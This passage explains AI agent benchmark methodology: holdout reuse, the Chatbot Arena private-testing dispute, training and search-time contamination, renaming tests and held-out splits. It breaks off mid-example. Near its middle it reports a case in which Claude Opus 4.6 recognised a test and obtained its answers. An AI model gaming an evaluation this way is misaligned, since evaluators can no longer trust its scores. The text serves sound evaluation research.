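
In the simulation, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting and reported an accuracy within about four points of the true value. In theory, the number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set. However, it can handle only a limited number of disagreements between the training and held-out scores, and *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that this limit grows only with the square of the set's size.

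The formal guarantee requires too many tasks to be practical for agent tests. With the constants in the theorem by Dwork and colleagues, answering 20 questions to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence would take more than a million held-out tasks. They used much looser settings in their own simulation and say the theoretical values aren't meant for direct use. A team with 200 tasks can still follow the principle of releasing as little information as possible.

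The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's own remedy, is simpler. It publishes a new score only if the submission beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. This keeps contestants from tuning their submissions to small fluctuations in the score. The practical version sets the margin at one standard error of the paired difference. In the earlier comparison of systems A and B on 200 tasks, that was three points, so the Ladder would not have reported a two-point gain. In theory, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which grows far more slowly with the number of submissions than √(k/n). Contestants can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data that guarantees a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

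Blum and Hardt's attack badly biased the ordinary leaderboard's scores, but the Ladder's stayed close to the truth. Real contestants did much less harm. In a photo-rating competition on Kaggle, 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions against 3,600 public test items. Their public scores were no better than their scores on 8,400 private items, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because people who use a test set only to check whether a new system clearly beats the old one are already following the Ladder's rule. Most agent tests have far fewer than 3,600 items, though, so the same habits are riskier there.

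### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, asks people to choose between two anonymous chatbots' answers and turns their votes into a rating for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies had tested many versions privately and published the score of only one. Meta had tested at least 27 before releasing Llama 4.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models to see how much ratings differ by chance. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, testing many versions and keeping the best raised the expected rating, but the paper is inconsistent about the amount. It gives about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about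 50 points for 20 versions in another.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. The simulated gain depends on how widely the versions' ratings vary, and LMArena says Singh and colleagues chose that spread arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It adds that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap and that the bias fades as new votes arrive after release. It also argues that any provider may test several versions and that helping companies find their best model is a good thing.

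The overlapping intervals don't weaken the criticism, because a company can exploit chance differences between equal models by picking the one with the highest score. The intervals extend about 21 points to each side, which implies a standard error of about 11, so the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would start out roughly 21 points too high. More votes per model would reduce both the standard error and this excess, so LMArena's lower figure is plausible for 3,000 votes. If the versions really differ, part of the winner's lead is real and will last.

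LMArena's first reply stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected that this doesn't address the central complaint, since a company can still use the scores to choose which model to release and leave the others unpublished. Singh and colleagues want every tested version's score published permanently, and suggest limiting each company to, for example, three versions at a time. LMArena instead promised that if more than ten models were tested privately in parallel, it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

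New votes can correct a rating because they are cast on new questions that weren't used to choose the model. A fixed list, such as the 50 τ-bench airline tasks, gets no new tasks, so rerunning the chosen agent on it can't remove the advantage of a prompt that happens to suit those tasks.

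## Contamination in training and during the test

Anyone, including developers who collect web pages to train language models, can download the 50 τ-bench airline tasks. An agent with web access can also find published tasks and their answers during the test. Training on test tasks, looking up their answers, and tuning a prompt on the test scores are all forms of contamination.

### What can leak into training

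Developers try to keep test material out of the training data, but they can't be sure they have succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model warns that contamination may have inflated this score.

A mathematics problem can leak into training data with or without its answer. A tool-use task has two more parts that can leak, its tools and its environment. The table shows what each kind of leak would mean for the τ-bench task in which Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle.

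| Part in the training data | In the Mei Davis task | What the model could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The correct call, with its order and item numbers | It can pass without working anything out |
| Request | The instructions for the simulated customer | It knows the problem but not the solution |
| Tools | `return_delivered_order_items`, used for other customers | It has practised with these functions |
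| Environment | The shop's rules, database and simulated customer | It already knows that a delivered order allows only one return or exchange |

Ordinary exam questions don't have the last two problems, because they consist only of text, which developers can remove completely from the training data. But a tool-use task runs inside software that it shares with many other tasks, so developers could delete all 115 of τ-bench's retail tasks from the training data and still train a model on thousands of new requests in the same shop.

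Developers have a reason to train models in public benchmark environments. A working shop with rules, a database and a simulated customer takes effort to build, and a public benchmark provides one ready-made. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lists two training sets that reuse such environments. APIGen-MT uses the one from τ-bench, and a set from NVIDIA uses the one from τ²-bench.

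Whether training on the test environment's tools and rules counts as contamination depends on which tasks the score is supposed to represent. A company that trains an agent on its own tools and rules is preparing it for the job, and new tasks in the same environment give a fair estimate of how well it will do there. The same score would probably overstate how well the agent would do at a company whose tools and rules it hasn't trained on. Leaked answers are a problem for both estimates.

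### An audit of shared tools

Kim and colleagues measured this kind of overlap in their own work. Their test has 145 tasks that use live Korean public APIs, the interfaces through which government bodies and other institutions provide data on subjects such as laws, company filings and traffic. The average task takes about five tool calls, and the result of one call often supplies an argument for the next. They trained two small Qwen3.5 models on 1,781 other tasks, which language models had generated from the same group of APIs. They then compared the two sets of tasks at several levels:

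| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Test requests that appear word for word in training | 0 of 145 |
| Functions needed in the test that training also used | 135 of 217 (62.2%) |
| Test tasks that need only functions unseen in training | 18 of 145 (12.4%) |
| Links between functions in the test that training also used | 0 of 178 |

A link here means the output of one function supplies an argument of another. For example, one function might return a company's code, and a second might use that code to fetch the company's accounts.

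Kim and colleagues call the absence of identical requests the strongest available evidence that their training data didn't contaminate the test, but the comparison of links is better evidence. Experts wrote the test requests and language models wrote the training requests, so two requests for the same information would hardly ever match word for word. The absence of identical requests therefore rules out copying but not paraphrase. The comparison of links would detect a training task that chained the same functions in the same way, however the request was worded.

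The audit also made it possible to test the model on unfamiliar tools. Three of the platforms that supply the data were not used in training, and 31 test tasks use them. At least 13 of these tasks also use a general-purpose calculator that did appear in training, which is why the number is higher than the 18 tasks with only unseen functions. The smaller model solved 9 of the 31 tasks in at least one of four attempts before training, and 16 after.

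That is a gain of 22.6 percentage points, compared with 15.9 points on the whole test, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the improvement isn't confined to platforms seen in training. This is probably right, but 31 tasks is a small sample. If the trained model still solved all nine tasks that the original model had solved, McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.016. If it lost two of them and gained nine others, the p-value is 0.065. The gain on the other 114 tasks was smaller, at 14.0 points, but the difference between the two gains is only about one standard error, so it is little evidence that training helped more on unfamiliar platforms.

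An audit like this covers only the training data that the researchers can inspect. The Qwen3.5 models had already been through general training on data that Kim and colleagues didn't choose, which may have included official documentation for the same public APIs.

### Training on the benchmark's own tools

In *GENESISFUNC*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) deliberately took all their training tools from the evaluation set of BFCL, the function-calling leaderboard, removing near-duplicates until 1,000 tools remained. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new conversations around these tools, then trained Qwen3-8B on them. Its score rose from 88.6% to 93.3% on BFCL's expert-written items and from 77.8% to 83.8% on the user-contributed items. On both sets it overtook Qwen3-32B, which is four times its size.

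Xu and colleagues report BFCL as "in-domain" for this reason and use API-Bank and ACEBench to test the model on unfamiliar tools. Kim and colleagues trained on Korean public APIs, so they used BFCL to test their model on unfamiliar tools. The same BFCL score therefore supports different claims for the two models, which a leaderboard that lists only scores would not show.

Another experiment by Xu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much training on a test's tools helps a model. They added ACEBench's tools to the training set, generated conversations for them and trained the model again. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

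| Source of the training tools | BFCL | API-Bank | ACEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 83.20 | 55.56 | 70.79 |
| BFCL | 88.55 | 64.79 | 78.64 |
| BFCL and ACEBench | 87.89 | 65.11 | 81.87 |

Training on BFCL's tools alone raised the ACEBench score by 7.9 points, so much of what the model learned carried over to tools it hadn't practised with. Adding ACEBench's own tools raised the score by another 3.2 points. The other two scores changed by less than one point, so the larger amount of training data is unlikely to explain this increase. Having seen the tools accounted for a little under a third of the total 11.1-point gain.

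This result comes from one small model on one benchmark, and the share could be quite different elsewhere. But 3.2 points is more than the gap between the leading agents on several leaderboards discussed earlier. A developer could gain that much without copying any test requests or answers, and a search for identical requests would find nothing.

### Renaming the tools

Outsiders usually can't see a model's training data, so they look for signs of memorisation in its behaviour. One approach measures the probability a model assigns to a text, on the theory that it will assign higher probability to text it was trained on. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies which found that such detectors do little better than chance at telling training data from similar data outside the training set.

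Another approach is to rename the functions. In τ-bench, an evaluator could rename `return_delivered_order_items` to `func_12` everywhere, keep its description and behaviour, and run the test again. A model that can work from the description should still call the function when appropriate, but one that had memorised which function follows which request might not. Researchers have therefore often taken a lower score after renaming as evidence of memorisation.

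Elder, Murthi and colleagues (2025), in *Live API-Bench*, renamed tools for a different purpose, which was to find out how much agents rely on names. They turned questions about 11 databases into tool-use tasks and built three sets of tools for them:

- SLOT has seven general functions, such as `filter_data` and `sort_data`, which the agent must combine.
- SEL splits these into more specific functions and adds one for each column of data, for 1,256 in all.
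- REST has 1,250 functions, each written to answer a particular kind of question in a single call.

They then replaced every function name with `FUNC_` and a number, did the same for the arguments, and left the descriptions in place. The agents' completion rate fell by about 3% on REST and almost to zero on SLOT and SEL. Even with the original names, the best agent completed only 15% of the SLOT tasks and 17% of the SEL tasks.

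Memory of the tools can't explain the collapse, because Elder and colleagues made the tools for this benchmark and the agents used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. Their explanation is that the REST descriptions state exactly what each function does, while the SLOT and SEL descriptions are generic and hard to interpret without the names. An evaluator who used renaming to look for memorisation would have wrongly concluded that the models had memorised the SLOT and SEL tools.

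### Why a lower score doesn't prove memorisation

Bisharat and colleagues tested the renaming method directly. In their tasks, a language model reads an English description of a system and, without calling any tools, writes a formal specification in TLA+, a language that engineers use to find design errors before they build something. A program called a model checker then explores the states the specified system can reach and checks whether the required properties hold. TLA+ suits this test because the checker can also confirm that a renamed task still describes the same system.

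One study replaced the names in 111 tasks with random strings and ran both versions five times. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote correct specifications in 28.3% of runs with the original names and 18.2% with the random ones, a drop of 10.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 5.0 to 15.7). Such a drop is usually attributed to memorization, which would account for about a third of the model's original score.

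Most of the drop came from the grader. In 78 of the 111 tasks, the grader checked for at least one name that the description didn't mention. One task describes a barrier that holds processes until all have arrived. The grader checked for properties called `TypeOK` and `BarrierProperty`, which a model might guess because the first is a common convention and the second is an obvious choice. After renaming, it checked for `Octvcq` and `Bvwcdylhaazalut`, which nobody could guess, so a correct specification failed. On the 78 tasks with hidden names, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 11.3% to zero.

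Bisharat and colleagues then regraded the same answers with a method that compares the behaviour of the specified systems and ignores names. On the 90 tasks this method covers, the drop for Claude Opus 4.8 shrank from 10.4 points to 3.1, with an interval from −0.9 to 7.3. The drop for GPT-5 shrank from 2.4 points to zero.

Even a drop under the fairer grader might have nothing to do with memory, because unfamiliar names can make a task harder. To measure this, the researchers needed models whose exposure to the tasks they controlled. They split the tasks into two halves and trained two copies of the same model, one on each half. Every task was then familiar to one copy and new to the other. For each task, they calculated

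extra drop = (original − renamed) for the copy that saw it − (original − renamed) for the copy that didn't.

The second bracket is the cost of the new names alone. The extra drop is the part that training on the task caused. They did this for two model families, with these results in percentage points and 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop on unseen tasks | 4.9 (2.0 to 8.4) | 1.3 (−2.0 to 4.9) |
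| Extra drop on seen tasks | 3.3 (−0.2 to 7.3) | 3.6 (−0.9 to 8.2) |
| Total drop on seen tasks | 8.2 | 4.9 |

Renaming clearly lowered the Qwen model's score on tasks it had not seen in this training. More than half of its total drop on seen tasks would have occurred without any memory of them. Gemma showed the opposite pattern, but the intervals are too wide to conclude that the two models differ. An evaluator who knew only the total drop could not have separated the effect of memory from the effect of renaming itself.

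A steady score doesn't prove that a model has memorised nothing, either. Training the Qwen model on a task made each token of the reference answer about 40% more probable on average. After renaming, the advantage was still about 20%, so much of the memorisation remained.

Some of these problems should be smaller for tool calls. The harness always gives the model the names of its functions, so a grader has no reason to require a name the model hasn't seen. But the evaluator has to rename the tools consistently, because if a policy document, an error message or the answer key still used the old name, correct runs could fail, and those failures would look like signs of memorisation.

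A renaming test needs a control group. An evaluator can write new tasks that use the same tools as the published ones, rename the tools in both sets, and compare how much the model's score drops on each. If the drop is much larger on the published tasks, memory of those tasks is a plausible cause. This control can't detect familiarity with the tools, because both sets of tasks use the same ones. It also works only if renaming makes the published and new tasks harder by about the same amount. Bisharat and colleagues avoided that assumption by using the same tasks for both groups, which only someone who can train the model can do.

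The comparison takes many tasks because its result is a difference between two differences. If there are 200 old and 200 new tasks, and each drop has a standard error of 3.0 points, as in the earlier paired example, the standard error of the difference between the drops is 3.0 · √2, or 4.2 points. For 80% power, memory would have to account for a drop of about 12 points, which is far more than Bisharat and colleagues found in models they had trained on the tasks.

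### Finding the answers during the test

An agent in τ-bench can reach only an invented database, so it cannot look up the answer key. An agent that can search the web, however, might find a published copy of the test. This is called search-time contamination, and it can affect a model even if its training data contained none of the test.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied agents that search the web over many turns before answering a question. They distinguish three kinds of contamination and detect each one differently:

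- In benchmark metadata leakage, a search returns a link that appears to lead to test material. The detector compares web addresses with a list of patterns, which includes sites that host data sets, exam-preparation sites and the names of the tests.
- In question-context leakage, the agent opens a page that contains the question's wording or its source but not the answer. The detector finds the longest passage that the page shares with the question and divides its length by that of the question. If a page repeats 270 consecutive characters of a 300-character question, the overlap is 0.9.
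- In explicit answer leakage, the page contains both the question and the correct answer. A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the retrieved text and decides whether it directly supports the answer.

The list of address patterns is bound to miss some sites, and it also matches many harmless pages on sites such as GitHub. The judge was more reliable. On one test, people confirmed every leak it reported, and it found 83.3% of the leaks they had identified, though that is only about ten out of 12. On a larger test, people confirmed about 95% of the reported leaks but didn't look for any that the judge had missed.

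Most of the experiments used Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model whose searches the researchers could follow step by step. They gave it questions from six medical benchmarks and found leaks in all six. The following table is calculated from their counts.

| Test | Questions | Answer found online | Score when answer found | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 97.1% | 91.3% |
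| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 97.6% | 94.9% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 94.9% | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 73.9% | 40.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, subset | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 100% | 24.8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 88.9% | 76.2% |

Wang and colleagues report that contamination raised scores by up to 4%. Once the agent had retrieved a leaked answer, its accuracy exceeded 95% on only three of the six tests, one of which had just three leaked answers, and it was 73.9% on MedXpertQA. They therefore overstate the result when they say that accuracy exceeded 95% however difficult the test was. An agent that finds a leaked answer can still fail, partly because websites sometimes list the answer options in a different order, which can mislead it at first. Leaked answers still had a very large effect on the two hardest tests.

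The 4% comes from the subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. It is the gap between the overall score of 24.8% and the score of 20.8% on the 77 questions with no sign of a leak. But the agent found the answers to only three of the 149 questions, which added at most 2.0 points to its score. The rest of the gap must come from something else, such as chance or the other questions being easier.

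### Comparing leaked and unleaked questions

Subtracting one group's score from another's measures contamination only if the questions in both groups are equally difficult. Wang and colleagues state this assumption, but their results give reason to doubt it. On MedMCQA, the agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions, yet it scored 90.2% on the questions with no sign of a leak and 87.3% overall. The same subtraction would imply that contamination lowered its score by 2.9 points.

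A likely explanation is that agents search longer when a question is hard, which gives them more chances to come across test material. The agent got 61.7% right on the 115 MedMCQA questions where it found the question's wording but not the answer, compared with 84.4% on questions where it had only received a suspicious link. Seeing the question again is unlikely to have lowered its accuracy, so the agent was probably already struggling with those 115 questions.

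The comparison can also exaggerate the effect of contamination if websites are more likely to reproduce famous or simple questions, because the leaked group will then be easier.

For MedMCQA, the counts at least limit how much the leaks could have raised the agent's score. The agent answered 481 questions correctly after finding the answer, so the leaks added between 0 points, if it would have answered all of them correctly anyway, and 23 points, if it would have missed them all. If the leaked questions were as hard as the rest, on which it scored 84.9%, the leaks added about 2.4 points.

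Wang and colleagues also compared the agent's provisional answers to the same question before and after a leak, so differences in difficulty between questions don't affect the result. On MedMCQA, the share of correct answers rose from 19% to 79% on the turn after the agent found the answer. But they counted a turn without a provisional answer as wrong, so the 19% understates the agent's chance of success without the leak. The agent might well have reached the right answer on its own a few turns later.

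Frequent leaks don't necessarily change the score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it got 99 of the 100 right with web search and 97 without it. The high score without search might reflect medical knowledge, but the model may also have seen the questions in training, since MedQA has been public for years. Turning off search can't distinguish between these explanations.

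Limiting where an agent can search doesn't always prevent leaks. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search curated sources rather than the whole web, had no leaks on the same 100 MedQA questions. But its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions were made from the abstracts of medical papers included in those sources.

### Blocking the leaks and running the test again

Blocking a leak and having the agent retry the same question is a better way to estimate the leak's effect. Anthropic did this with BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In March 2026, it ran an improved detection system on Claude Opus 4.6's results. In the multi-agent configuration, the system flagged 11 problems that the earlier system had missed and the model had solved in an unintended way.

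Anthropic added the leaking sources to its list of blocked pages and ran the 11 problems again. The model still solved eight of them, so its score fell by three problems out of 1,266, from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as failures would have given 85.9%, which would have been too low because the model could find most of the answers legitimately.

Anthropic repeated these runs because the model had used a leak in them. All of them already counted as successes, so a second attempt could only lower the score or leave it unchanged, whereas repeating failed runs inflates it.

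For the single-agent configuration, Anthropic marked three newly flagged solutions as wrong without repeating the runs. This lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. It treats confirmed cases on Humanity's Last Exam the same way. This method takes less compute than repeating the runs, but it gives the model no credit for questions it could have answered without the leak.

The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost more correct answers without the leaks. Anthropic again flagged 11 problems in the multi-agent configuration, and the model solved only five of them when it reran them without the leaks. Its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%, a difference of seven problems, which is one more than the reruns account for. Across both models, 13 of the 22 flagged problems were still correct on the second attempt. With so few problems, the difference between the two models could easily be chance.

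These corrections are small compared with the sampling error. With 1,266 questions and a score of 86.6%, the standard error is about one percentage point, four times the correction for Claude Opus 4.6. A larger test would reduce the sampling error but not the corrections if its new questions leaked as often as the old ones.

The corrected score is also only as accurate as the detection. Anthropic's first system missed all 11 problems, and the improved one may have missed others. Blocking web pages does not prevent the model from using answers it learned in training.

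Most search-time contamination is accidental and occurs when an agent looking for facts comes across a page that contains the answer. But in two cases, according to an Anthropic post quoted in *LLM subverts evaluation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 recognised which test it was taking and obtained the answers. Evaluators therefore can't assume that an agent will find an answer key only by accident, which strengthens the case for private tests and newly generated tasks.

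## What to hold out and how to keep it unseen

A good score on held-out tasks is evidence only that the agent can handle the kind of novelty those tasks contain. If only the customer requests are new, the score doesn't show how the agent would do with new tools. Evaluators therefore have to decide what they want to claim before they split the tasks. They then have to keep the held-out tasks away from developers, training data and web search.

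### Matching the split to the claim

Suppose a team has built an agent for the τ-bench shop, where Mei Davis wanted to return her water bottle. The team could make several claims about the agent, and each needs a different held-out set:

| Claim | What to hold out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It can serve the shop's next customers | Requests | Another customer's return, with the same 15 tools |
| It can use unfamiliar tools | Tools | A gift-card function that played no part in development |
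| It can do other kinds of work | Domains | A bank with its own rules, database and tools |
| It will survive an update | Changed versions of known tools | The same return function under a new rule |

Splitting the tasks at random supports only the claim about the next customers, because most tools will appear on both sides. To hold out tools, the team has to choose them first and then remove every task that needs any of them from the development set. This can remove a large share of the tasks. A task in MCP-Atlas needs 4.1 tools on average, so if the team held out a random fifth of the tools, only about 40% of the tasks (0.8^4.1) would remain for development. Holding out a fifth of the servers would leave about 57%, since the average task uses 2.55 servers.

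In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a similar scale in 2024, with the rule that a more general claim needs a held-out set that differs more from the development set. They then checked 17 agent benchmarks against it:

| Intended generality | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of task, fixed conditions | More samples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
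| One kind of task, changing conditions | Samples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain | Kinds of task | 1 of 8 |
| Any task in any domain | Domains | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks met the standard, even though Kapoor and colleagues also gave credit for a stated plan to add a holdout. Seven had neither a holdout nor a stated plan to add one. The classification is partly guesswork because many benchmark papers didn't make clear how general the tested agents were meant to be.

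The agent STeP illustrates the problem. It led WebArena with 35.8%, more than twice the score of the best agent in the original WebArena paper and over ten points above its nearest rival. But its developers had written fixed procedures for the kinds of task in the benchmark. To open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, for example, STeP adds `/user/` and the user's name to the site's address. This works until the site changes its addresses. If each such step had a 99% chance of still working after a redesign, a task that needed 24 of them would have a 79% chance of still working.

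STeP's developers wanted to combine procedures for tasks known in advance, and the design makes sense for that purpose. The score misleads only readers who take it as a measure of how well agents use the web in general. Kapoor and colleagues expect that STeP would do far worse on unfamiliar websites, but WebArena had no held-out sites to test this on.

Several newer benchmarks do hold tasks back, but they differ in how closely those tasks resemble the public ones. Bandi and colleagues split MCP-Atlas at random, so its private half contains new requests for the same 36 servers. Of the 1,865 programming tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), 731 are public, 858 are held out and come from different code repositories, and 276 come from the private code of startups.

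### Tools that played no part in training

ToolBench, a 2023 collection of more than 16,000 real web functions, was an early source of tests with unseen tools. EvalScope's *ToolBench-Static* has 1,588 items with tools that appear in ToolBench's training data and 781 with tools that don't. It compares the model's next call with a reference answer without executing the call. The split was meaningful for models trained on little besides ToolBench's training data. A current model may have trained on any of this public data, so its score on the "unseen" items no longer shows how it handles new tools.

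Guo, Dong and colleagues built a newer test of this kind in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026). They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to rewrite tool descriptions so that agents make fewer mistakes. In one example, an agent called a function that looks up the year a scientific work appeared. The agent entered the title "Law of Universal Gravitation", and the call failed. When the description required the full title, the agent entered *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*.

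They collected 5,576 working functions from ToolBench, trained the rewriter on 991 of them and held out the 4,585 that appear in StableToolBench, a test derived from ToolBench. They also used requests for TMDB, a film database, and Spotify. GPT-4.1 attempted the same requests with both sets of descriptions:

| Test | Original descriptions | Rewritten descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| StableToolBench, one step | 59.2% | 60.7% |
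| StableToolBench, several steps | 33.5% | 44.6% |
| TMDB, 54 tools | 49.5% | 74.9% |
| Spotify, 40 tools | 34.9% | 49.3% |

These scores are probably higher than they would be in ordinary runs, because the harness made the correct call at each step regardless of which call the agent chose.

None of these tools appeared in the rewriter's fine-tuning, but Spotify and TMDB publish their documentation, which may have been in Qwen3's general training data. The rewriter could then have added facts from that documentation instead of inferring them from the function's definition. GPT-4.1's own knowledge can't explain the gains, because GPT-4.1 was the agent in both columns.

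Guo and colleagues also compared rewriting the tool descriptions with training the agent, this time using Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the agent. Training on the 991 tools raised its score on StableToolBench from 37.4% to 40.0%, and rewriting raised it to 40.1%. On TMDB and Spotify together, training raised the score from 54.1% to 55.0%, while rewriting raised it to 62.1%. An evaluator who used only StableToolBench, the nearer holdout, would have concluded that the two methods were equally good.

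### From customer support to other work

In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model in one line of business and tested it in others. CoreCraft is a simulated seller of computer parts with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and policies. The researchers split its tasks at random, trained GLM 4.6 on 1,000 of them by reinforcement learning and held out 150. They then gave the model three tests made by other groups. One of these, Toolathlon, has 108 tasks involving 32 applications and 604 tools, including managing computer clusters and grading students' assignments.

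| Test | Relation to the training tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft, held-out tasks | New requests, same shop and tools | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| τ²-bench, retail | Customer support in another shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| BFCL, parallel calls | Several function calls in one turn | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Toolathlon | Other applications and other work | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The gain was largest on the held-out CoreCraft tasks, but much of it carried over even to Toolathlon. Leaks from Toolathlon into GLM 4.6's general training probably don't explain the gain there, because they would have raised the score before the CoreCraft training as well as after it.

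The size of the Toolathlon gain, 6.8 points, is uncertain. Mehta and colleagues ran the test three times and report standard deviations of 2.2 and 0.6 points, but these measure only variation between runs of the same 108 tasks. If the two versions' results correlate at 0.5 across tasks, the standard error of the difference for the population of tasks is about 3.5 points, which puts the gain at just under two standard errors. The number of tasks passed in all three runs rose from 10 to 19.

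The 150 held-out CoreCraft tasks are less separate from training than the outside tests are. They use the same shop and tools as the training tasks, and the paper calls them the "held-out evaluation set used during training". If the researchers used scores on these tasks to decide when to stop training or which settings to keep, the 36.8% is somewhat too high.

Mehta and colleagues credit the transfer to the quality, diversity and realism of CoreCraft. They didn't train the model in a simpler environment for comparison, so any training in multi-step tool use might have worked equally well. They also work for Surge AI, which makes CoreCraft and has an interest in the result.

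A domain also includes the people an agent serves. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on τ²-bench's retail tasks with a simulated customer whose every word reached the agent. This raised its score from 46.7% to 53.9%. They then tested it with a customer whose sentences each had a 40% chance of being replaced by "[inaudible]". The untrained model scored 32.0% with this customer and the trained one 41.2%. The full benefit of training carried over, although the trained agent scored 12.7 points lower than it had with the first customer. An improvement can therefore transfer even if the agent performs worse in the new setting, so an evaluator who wants to test for transfer also needs the untrained model's score.

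### Known tools that have changed

Tools also change after developers have built an agent around them. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in a small artificial environment where they controlled every tool and the tasks were place searches and calculations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 examples in two ways, by having it imitate successful transcripts and by reinforcement learning. Both versions scored nearly perfectly while the environment stayed fixed. The researchers then changed the tools on 880 test items.

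The table shows how much accuracy fell, in percentage points, for the untrained model and for the one trained by imitation:

| Change | Untrained | Trained by imitation |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar tool's description now forbids using it | 29.8 | 50.4 |
| A tool's reply names a replacement for it | 8.5 | 45.3 |
| Two tools must now run in the opposite order | 8.5 | 28.0 |

The untrained model serves as a control, because its losses measure how much harder the changes made the tasks for a model with no habits from this sandbox. Training added between 20 and 37 points to the losses. Part of this increase is inevitable, since a model that solves more tasks before the changes can lose more points. But the replacement test suggests a learned habit as well, because the model trained by imitation often ignored the message, invented a successful result and carried on with the steps it had memorised.

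Reinforcement learning produced a more adaptable agent. It read changed descriptions more carefully and switched tools when told to, though reversing the order of two tools also badly hurt its performance. When a tool failed permanently and no alternative existed, the agent usually noticed the error but still made up an answer.

This holdout was more securely unseen than the others because the researchers built the sandbox themselves and kept all the test changes out of training. It is less secure as a test of their proposed remedy, which adds disturbed examples to the training data. The remedy raised the share of tasks with a fatal error that the imitation-trained model correctly refused from 0.2% to 99.6%. But the added examples include fatal errors with no alternative tool, so the test contained new cases of a kind of change the model had practised. The losses from forbidden tools and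 reversed order also shrank, to 4.1 and 9.8 points. These results are better evidence of adaptability because the added examples don't appear to include those changes.

The study covers one small, older model and simple tasks, so the size of the losses may not apply to current agents. A team can still easily copy the method by editing a few rules and descriptions in its own test environment and running the agent on both versions.

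### Freshly written tasks

Held-out material must stay unseen to be useful. One way to keep it unseen is to write tasks after the model's training has ended, so the model can't have trained on them and nobody has to keep them secret.

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) applied this idea to programming by collecting recent problem reports from software projects. The best combination of agent and model solved 19.25% of the new tasks, compared with 43.20% on the older SWE-bench. The gap could mean that agents had become too closely fitted to SWE-bench, or that the new tasks were harder.

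Comparing results within the new tasks helps to separate the possibilities. The best agent solved 22.96% of those from repositories that SWE-bench also uses and 18.89% of those from other repositories, even though the other repositories were generally smaller and simpler. The researchers read this as evidence that agents are tuned to SWE-bench's repositories. But familiarity with a repository is probably not the main cause of the drop from 43%, because the agent still scored about 20 points lower on new tasks from the familiar repositories than on the old tasks. Leaked solutions to the old tasks could account for some of this gap, and harder new tasks for the rest.

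Fresh tasks also make scores from different dates hard to compare. Mehta and colleagues list Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 24.84% on the held-out CoreCraft tasks and Gemini 3 Pro at 14.40% on a later task set. To compare this month's agent with last month's, an evaluator has to run both on the new tasks. Once those tasks are public, they are fresh only for models that have already finished training and can't find them on the web.

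### Generated tasks

A program can produce new tasks just before each test. In *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025) present such a program, FuncBenchGen. Each task asks for the value of a target variable, which the model can find only by calling several functions in a suitable order. The program builds a task in these steps:

1. The evaluator chooses the number of functions the solution needs, the length of its longest chain (called the depth) and the number of distractors.
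2. The program creates a chain of functions with that depth. Each one needs the output of the one before it, and the last one produces the target value.
3. It attaches the other required functions as additional inputs to functions already in the graph, without making a loop or a longer chain.
4. It adds the distractors. A connected distractor accepts the output of a required function but isn't needed for the target. A disconnected one can't use any value from the solution.
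5. It gives each function a meaningless name and each variable a random three-digit value.

The model sees the functions, the starting values and the name of the target variable, but not the graph. It has to work out the connections from the types of the inputs and outputs. In one example, `func_yep` takes a variable called `mfmjsy`, whose value is 731, and produces a result of type `type_beo` and subtype `subtype_dej`. Another function, `func_ayj`, needs an input of exactly that type and subtype. With invented results, a solution to a two-step task would be:

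```
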